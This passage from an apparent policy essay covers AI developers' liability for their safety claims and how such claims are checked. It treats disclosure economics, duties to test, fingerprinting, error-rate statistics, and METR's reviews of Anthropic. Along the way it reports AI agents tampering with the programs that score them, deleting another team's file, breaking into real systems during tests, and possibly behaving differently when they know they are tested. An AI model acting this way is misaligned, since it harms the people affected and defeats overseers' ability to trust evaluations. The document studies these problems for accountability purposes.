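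Buyers can draw conclusions from a developer's silence. Suppose five developers have error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and buyers know the range but not which developer has which rate. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each has the average rate of 3 per cent, so the developers at 1 and 2 per cent publish theirs to look better. Buyers then assume an average of 4 per cent for those still silent, which gives the developer at 3 per cent a reason to publish. The remaining two now average 4.5 per cent, so the developer at 4 per cent publishes as well. Only the developer at 5 per cent stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument in 1981. If it held in practice, under-claiming would be pointless, because buyers would assume the worst about anything a developer left out.

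Polinsky and Shavell identify one reason why a company's silence doesn't reliably signal bad test results, which is that the company may not have tested at all. As long as some companies are honestly ignorant, others can conceal bad results by staying silent too. A company that deliberately avoids testing therefore also makes concealment safer for the rest.

Developers might also claim too little because people aren't suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more from high guesses and the second from accurate ones, so the second should have treated silence as a sign of a very low number. Players with high numbers mostly revealed them and players with low ones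 mostly didn't, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. The silent players had accurately judged how guessers would respond, and those who expected trusting guesses withheld more.

A game with numbers leaves out reputation, rivals and journalists, so the experiment can't show how much AI developers can withhold without consequence. It does suggest that occasional buyers are most at risk. A small clinic may buy one agent and never learn its error rate, while a large company that buys models every few months and checks each one against its own records gets the repeated feedback that made players more sceptical. In summarising the research, VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". Policymakers could require system cards to include an entry for each important use, including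 "not tested" where that is true, so that a clinic could notice the gap and act on it.

### Making foreseeable use count

The most direct remedy for under-claiming is to hold developers responsible for all foreseeable uses, including those they exclude. The developer in the example at the start would then gain nothing from an empty exclusion. Product liability law already works this way, and the last sentence of the proposed rule would extend the approach to negligence.

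Once an exclusion no longer benefits the developer, over-claiming becomes a danger. The broad claim is worth 80 and the narrow one 70, so the developer has a reason to advertise the model for everything, including things it does badly. Express warranty can correct this. If unfulfilled promises in the broad claim would cost the developer another 15, that claim is worth only 65, less than the accurate narrow one. Developers need to face both kinds of liability, or they will claim too much or too little, depending on which costs them less.

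A second problem is that general-purpose models have almost endless foreseeable uses. If developers were fully liable for all of them, they might make useful models refuse whole subjects. Courts can limit this by giving developers substantial credit for measures that work. A developer that blocks most questions about doses should be in a better legal position than one that only forbids them, even if some questions get through.

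### Reading a company's statements together

Courts and regulators could also consider all of a company's statements about a product together. Tesla could not then have relied on its letters to the DMV without also answering for its marketing and its chief executive's statements. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it described its agent as experimental in its usage policy but as a replacement for staff in a sales pitch.

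Holding developers liable for their own claims could make them less candid. Moore's answer to the DMV was valuable because it was frank, and an engineer who expects to be quoted in a lawsuit will let a lawyer answer instead. American health law offers a partial solution. Since 2005, a federal statute has kept hospitals' voluntary reports about medical errors out of most lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the original medical records. Legislators could similarly protect what a developer's staff tell a regulator in confidence, while leaving the underlying test results open to discovery. Courts should also give less weight to an executive's offhand prediction than to a specific statement in a contract or system card.

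### Requiring tests and records

Neither approach covers a developer that never looked for the danger. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this amounted to knowing about the patent. But the doctrine requires proof that the company believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. It probably wouldn't apply to a developer that never got round to testing medical questions.

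A duty to test avoids the argument about motive. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider several penalties for developers that lose a tort case:

- extra damages, beyond the victim's loss, if the developer failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so;
- extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of harm;
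- personal liability for its directors and officers if it had hired no such investigators and the harm was catastrophic; and
- similar penalties after a catastrophe if it left out a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might have prevented the harm.

All four reforms depend on the victim winning the case. A developer that doesn't investigate its risks makes a win less likely, so the extra damages would have to be large enough to make up for the cases that victims never bring or can't prove. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such reform would be enough, and concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

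If tests are compulsory, companies may do exactly what the rules specify and no more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A list of compulsory AI tests would go out of date much faster than a rule about mattresses. A better duty would specify the kinds of harm a developer must investigate and how much effort it must make, and leave the choice of tests to the developer and an outside evaluator. That would cost more and burden small developers most, so the duty should grow with a model's abilities and number of users.

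Missing records need a separate rule. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, would allow an inference against a developer that fails to keep its test records. Without a duty to keep them, that inference is hard to obtain. In American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side, and companies that routinely delete files before anyone threatens to sue usually avoid that instruction.

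Drawing an inference against a developer from missing records doesn't address tests that were never run, so it works only alongside a duty to test. It can also be unfair, since small companies lose files innocently. And a developer that fears the inference may store everything, including users' private conversations. Limiting the duty to keep records to test results, release decisions and serious incidents would avoid most of these problems.

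### Treating usage data as knowledge

A developer that runs its own model can often see how people use it. Courts could presume that the developer knows whatever a reasonable review of its usage data would have shown. If 4 per cent of the clinic's 5,000 yearly questions concern medication, the developer has 200 such questions on its servers. A random sample of 100 from all 5,000 would very probably include at least one, so the developer could hardly claim that the agent dealt only with parcels and bills.

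The presumption means a developer gains nothing by not looking at the data, but it also gives the developer a reason not to keep the data. Some business customers, including hospitals, already ask AI companies to store nothing, for good privacy reasons. A developer could offer the same terms to everyone and describe them as a courtesy. It could also publish the weights, as Ramakrishnan fears, and then it would not see how people use the model.

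Courts could respond by asking what the developer could have learned without storing anyone's conversations. Software can sort questions by subject as they arrive and keep only the totals, which would be enough to show that a customer-service agent was handling 200 medication questions a year. The totals wouldn't show how many of the answers were wrong, so someone would have to check the answers to find out. A developer that publishes weights can't count anything after release. It should have to show that it considered, before release, how strangers were likely to use the model, and it should not be able to cite the missing logs in its defence.

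## How claims can be checked after release

A count of medication questions would tell a developer how customers use its agent, but a court may also need to know whether the developer's claims about the agent were true. Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent releases a new version and claims that it gives a wrong answer in only 1 of every 1,000 customer sessions. To check this, somebody has to:

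1. record what the developer claimed, for which version of the model and under what test conditions;
2. confirm that customers are using the version the developer tested;
3. repeat the test without relying on the developer;
4. compare the claim with what happens in real use; and
5. if the figures differ, work out whether the claim was false when the developer made it or whether something changed later.

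### Recording the claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a publication date, lists the models it covers and includes a change log for later edits. A full record would also include the hidden instructions and tools the model had during each test, and the rules for marking an answer wrong.

The failure rate of a model's safeguards also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, attackers seeking help with chemical weapons get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer would rather publish the per-attempt rate because it is lower.

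Many safety claims are too vague to record in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's research speed, but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature until companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence. That is probably right about loss of control, because there is no settled test for it. An error rate for customer questions is much easier to check, because it takes only a sample of sessions and the correct answers.

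### Confirming which model is running

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2 per cent. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, measured about 10 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI had probably let the model use more computing power on each problem than Epoch did, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December and had been tuned for use in products. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 under less generous conditions. So the December claim may have been true, but a customer who bought o3 in April because of it would have got a different model under the same name.

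Outsiders can sometimes detect such a switch from a model's answers, a technique known as *fingerprinting*. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the original weights. Their method typically needed only about ten answers to each prompt. A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse. The method also needs a baseline, so for a closed model an outsider would have to save a large set of answers on release day.

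A developer can also publicly record which model it tested by running the model's file through a *hash function*, which produces a short string of characters, and publishing the string on the day of the test. Changing a single number in the file would produce a different string, so a court could later confirm that a stored model was the one tested. But the string doesn't show what the developer's servers are running, or what instructions and filters are used with the model.

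Two more ambitious methods try to prove that a particular model produced a particular result:

- **Cryptographic proof.** A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that a model with a given hash produced an answer, without revealing its weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems are faster, but proving a long test of a frontier agent, which may make thousands of passes for each task, remains impractical.
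- **Hardware-based proof.** Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. This is much faster. In 2025, however, researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys from such chips. The developer, whose claim is in question, often has that access.

Neither method improves the test. A developer could prove beyond doubt that its agent had answered 500 easy questions about parcels.

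### Repeating the test

Gray Swan's independent tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

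GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, a difference large enough to see without careful statistics. But the benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so its estimates for individual models are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8. If Anthropic had claimed a rate of 2 or 7 per cent, this test couldn't have shown that the claim was wrong. It could easily have refuted a claim that the model "never" cheats, since a single run with cheating is enough.

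The tasks were also fairly ordinary. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal reports some support for this argument in Anthropic's research, where models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Even so, nobody can convert a cheating rate on these tasks into an error rate for a clinic.

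Because the test items are private, outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair and have to trust Gray Swan. The company funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. One of Nvidia's own models did very badly in Gray Swan's test of resistance to planted instructions, which is mildly reassuring about the company's independence. Neither independent tests nor a developer's own tests can rule out that a model recognised it was being tested.

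### Counting errors in real use

Suppose the clinic reviews 1,000 of its sessions with the new agent and finds 2 with wrong answers. That is double the claimed rate, but it is no evidence that the claim is false. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding at least k of them is approximately

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where λ is the number the claim predicts. The clinic should expect one error, so λ is 1 and the chance of finding two or more is 1 − 0.368 − 0.368, or about 26 per cent.

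Now suppose that a court orders a random sample of 10,000 sessions from all the developer's customers, and reviewers find 18 errors. The observed rate is slightly lower than the clinic's, but the evidence against the claim is much stronger:

| | Clinic's sample | Court's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors the claim predicts | 1 | 10 |
| Errors found | 2 | 18 |
| Chance of at least that many if the claim is true | 26% | 1.4% |
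| Plausible true rate (95% confidence) | 0.2 to 7.2 per 1,000 | 1.1 to 2.8 per 1,000 |

A small deployer is unlikely to detect a false claim on its own. Consider a reviewer who rejects a claim only when the observed result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the claim were true. If the true rate were twice the claimed one, the reviewer would detect the false claim 84 per cent of the time with a sample of 10,000, but only 14 per cent of the time with a sample of 1,000.

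The 1.4 per cent figure is the chance of such a bad result if the claim is true, but a lawyer might mistakenly present it to the jury as the chance that the claim is true. To estimate the latter, the jury needs an alternative error rate for comparison and a view of how likely each rate was before seeing the result. Eighteen errors are about 12 times more likely if the true rate is 2 in 1,000 than if it is the claimed 1 in 1,000. A juror who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 92 per cent confident in the higher one. A juror who began 90 per cent confident in the developer's figure, perhaps because its testing looked careful, should now be about 57 per cent confident in the higher rate, which barely meets the civil standard of more likely than not.

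A court should also ask how many claims the plaintiff's experts checked. If they checked 70 accurate claims of this kind, they could expect about one to look this bad by chance.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 1 good session in 1,000 as an error, they will add about 10 false errors to the court's sample, as many as the claim allows. Automated reviewers often miss real errors instead. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its measurements of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its tool for reviewing transcripts. The errors also may not be independent. If 15 of the 18 came from one customer with a broken database, the sample would show little about other customers.

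Sampling works for fairly common errors, but finding rare and serious incidents requires an exhaustive search, and the result depends on what the search covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three, and Anthropic later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million using simple signs of internet access, and had Claude review those, which turned up nothing else as serious.

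Anthropic noticed that transcripts were missing from its own check only while it was collecting records requested by METR, an outside organization. The final review still relied on one of its Claude models to judge the behaviour of others, so an independent reviewer would want to check a sample of what that model dismissed.

### Was the claim false when made?

Eighteen errors in 10,000 sessions might mean that the developer's original figure was wrong. But the developer might also have updated the model, or customers might have begun to ask harder questions. If it kept the version it tested, an expert can usually separate these explanations by running that version again:

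| Tested version on questions like the original ones | Tested version on recent customer questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the claimed rate | Either result | The claim was wrong from the start |
| Meets it | Misses it | Customers are asking different questions |
| Meets it | Meets it | A later update, tool or setting caused the errors |

The questions in the first column should be new ones of the same kind, because the developer's model might have done well on the original set by chance.

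Developers routinely retire old models, so this check depends on whether they keep copies. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep certain records, but the list doesn't include the AI model itself. The bill would also let a court consider whether the developer had tested again after a significant change (Tsalidis).

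A claim can be wrong from the start without anybody having lied. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own models, says that Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap at the time. An investor suing for fraud would have a weak case if the mistake was honest. In a negligence case, a jury would ask why nobody had noticed the gap for eleven months. Under an express warranty, the reason for the mistake wouldn't matter.

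If a figure no longer holds because customers' questions have changed, the developer's statement was true when made. But if the developer learns of the change and leaves the old figure on its website, it misleads new customers and should be liable for that from the day it learned.

The same records can support two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, while newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A claim that the newer models are safer would be true if better training explains the improvement,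 but might be false if awareness of the test does.

### Scoring a probability

Some claims are forecasts of a single event, such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that outside testers will break this safeguard within a month." Even if testers break it, the forecast may have been reasonable, so a court can't refute it from that outcome alone. However, anyone can score a series of such forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

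The usual way to score probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a developer gives each of 100 safeguards a 10 per cent chance of being broken, and testers break 30 of them. The developer's score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25. It would have scored 0.21 by saying 30 per cent each time, and its forecasts did no better than saying 50 per cent each time, which also scores 0.25.

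Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If something valuable, such as a regulator's trust or the price of insurance, depended on the score, developers would lose by claiming too little or too much.

The Brier score works badly for rare events. If the true chance of an accident is 1 per cent, a developer that says 0.1 per cent will on average score less than 1 per cent worse than an honest one. The same understatement makes the *logarithmic score* about 25 per cent worse. Under that score, a forecaster who gives an event probability p receives a penalty of −log(p) if it happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the better choice for dangerous abilities, but a developer would need a long record of forecasts before either score meant much, and no such record will exist for a catastrophe that nobody expects to see twice.

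Forecasts made in words rather than numbers are hard to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case in numbered claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The numbering lets critics say exactly which step fails, but people understand such phrases very differently. The standard that American intelligence agencies follow defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent, which would be an alarming probability for this kind of misalignment. Even a rough figure would be more useful.

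### Hindsight in court

Courts nearly always examine a forecast after something has gone wrong, and knowing the outcome distorts people's judgment of how likely it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged beforehand thought it should. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent called the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference, though courts rely on much the same instruction.

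A claim with a recorded date gives jurors firmer evidence than their own impression of the risk. If the developer estimated one wrong answer in 1,000 sessions, they can ask what a reasonable company would have done about that error rate, regardless of what happened to the patient in the case. But hindsight can also affect how they read the claim. A system card may list dozens of possible dangers, and the one that occurred will look like a specific prediction. Showing the jury the whole list would help. A court could also appoint an expert to assess the developer's testing from its pre-release records alone, without telling the expert what happened afterwards.

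### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most thorough outside checks of a developer's safety claims, and they show how much such checks depend on access. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low. In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how the reviews differed (METR, 2026). For that work, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

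In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later tests of the model supported it. Under *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead by leaving out facts about its basis, so investors could complain about the poor support even if the conclusion was right.

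The report METR reviewed had no redactions to assess, but it was less open than this suggests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the report's argument relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had summarised but not published.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it, but did neither. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence had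 suggested, so even a careful public reader would have been too reassured.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems that month as its own risk assessors have, and no longer had a veto over METR's published risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may say when it has done so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

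The new terms mattered in November, when METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment involved eleven weeks of work and about 15 interviews, and that METR took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. By contrast, METR's earlier study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could state that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

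Readers can examine the public part of the case, a benchmark on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The ratio is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Readers have to trust METR about the evidence that isn't public, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

METR also checked Anthropic's public statement in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 on one indicator from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's wide range shows that Anthropic's statement sounded more certain than the evidence allowed, but not that it was false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning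 threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted that announcement.

### Who could do the checking

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, through discovery | Internal tests, drafts and logs, with witnesses under oath | They act only after somebody has sued |
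| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand, from every developer | They need technical staff and legal powers |
| Independent evaluators | The released model, and whatever else the developer agrees to show | The developer can restrict access or redact findings |
| Insurers | What they insist on seeing before they sell a policy | They have little reason to publish it |

Courts have the strongest powers to check claims. A judge could order Anthropic to produce the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, under an order that keeps the evidence confidential. Congress could also demand the evidence. The writer Kelsey Piper has suggested that it should, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses her suggestion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But courts are slow, and many cases settle before outsiders learn what the documents contained.

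In their Carnegie report on California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues favour a division of labour they call "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what they say. Under the law, reports of serious incidents already go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but Singer and colleagues conclude that the state also needs stronger outside evaluators and fuller information about those incidents.

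The "verify" half is much less developed. SB 53 requires no independent audits. Experts who can rerun a test of a frontier model are scarce, and an emergency agency isn't an obvious place to find them. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the emergency agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the report wrong, but a state that wants independent checks will have to pay well enough to keep the people who do them.

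Independent evaluators can start work before anyone is hurt, and they have found real problems even with limited access, but they depend on the developer's consent. Cotra argues that they should publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Courts could encourage this by giving little weight to a favourable review if the developer chose the evaluator, limited what it saw and could veto the result.

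Insurers have a more direct reason to get the answer right. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Suppose an insurer promises the clinic agent's customers $1 million if an independent reviewer finds more than 20 errors in 10,000 sessions. If the true error rate is the claimed 1 in 1,000, the insurer has about a 0.16 per cent chance of paying, and its expected cost is about $1,600. At 2 in 1,000, the chance is about 44 per cent and the expected cost about $440,000. The insurer will therefore want its own test before it sets a price, and a developer that can't get a reasonable quote has probably claimed too much.

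However, the guarantee would pay the customers, and an injured patient would still have to sue. It would also cover only the errors the policy describes, so the insurer might never test medication questions. In 2025, some large insurers instead asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They feared that one faulty model could injure thousands of customers at once, which would prevent them from spreading risk in the usual way. Claims about catastrophes are even harder to insure, because there are no past losses to base a price on and no insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes.
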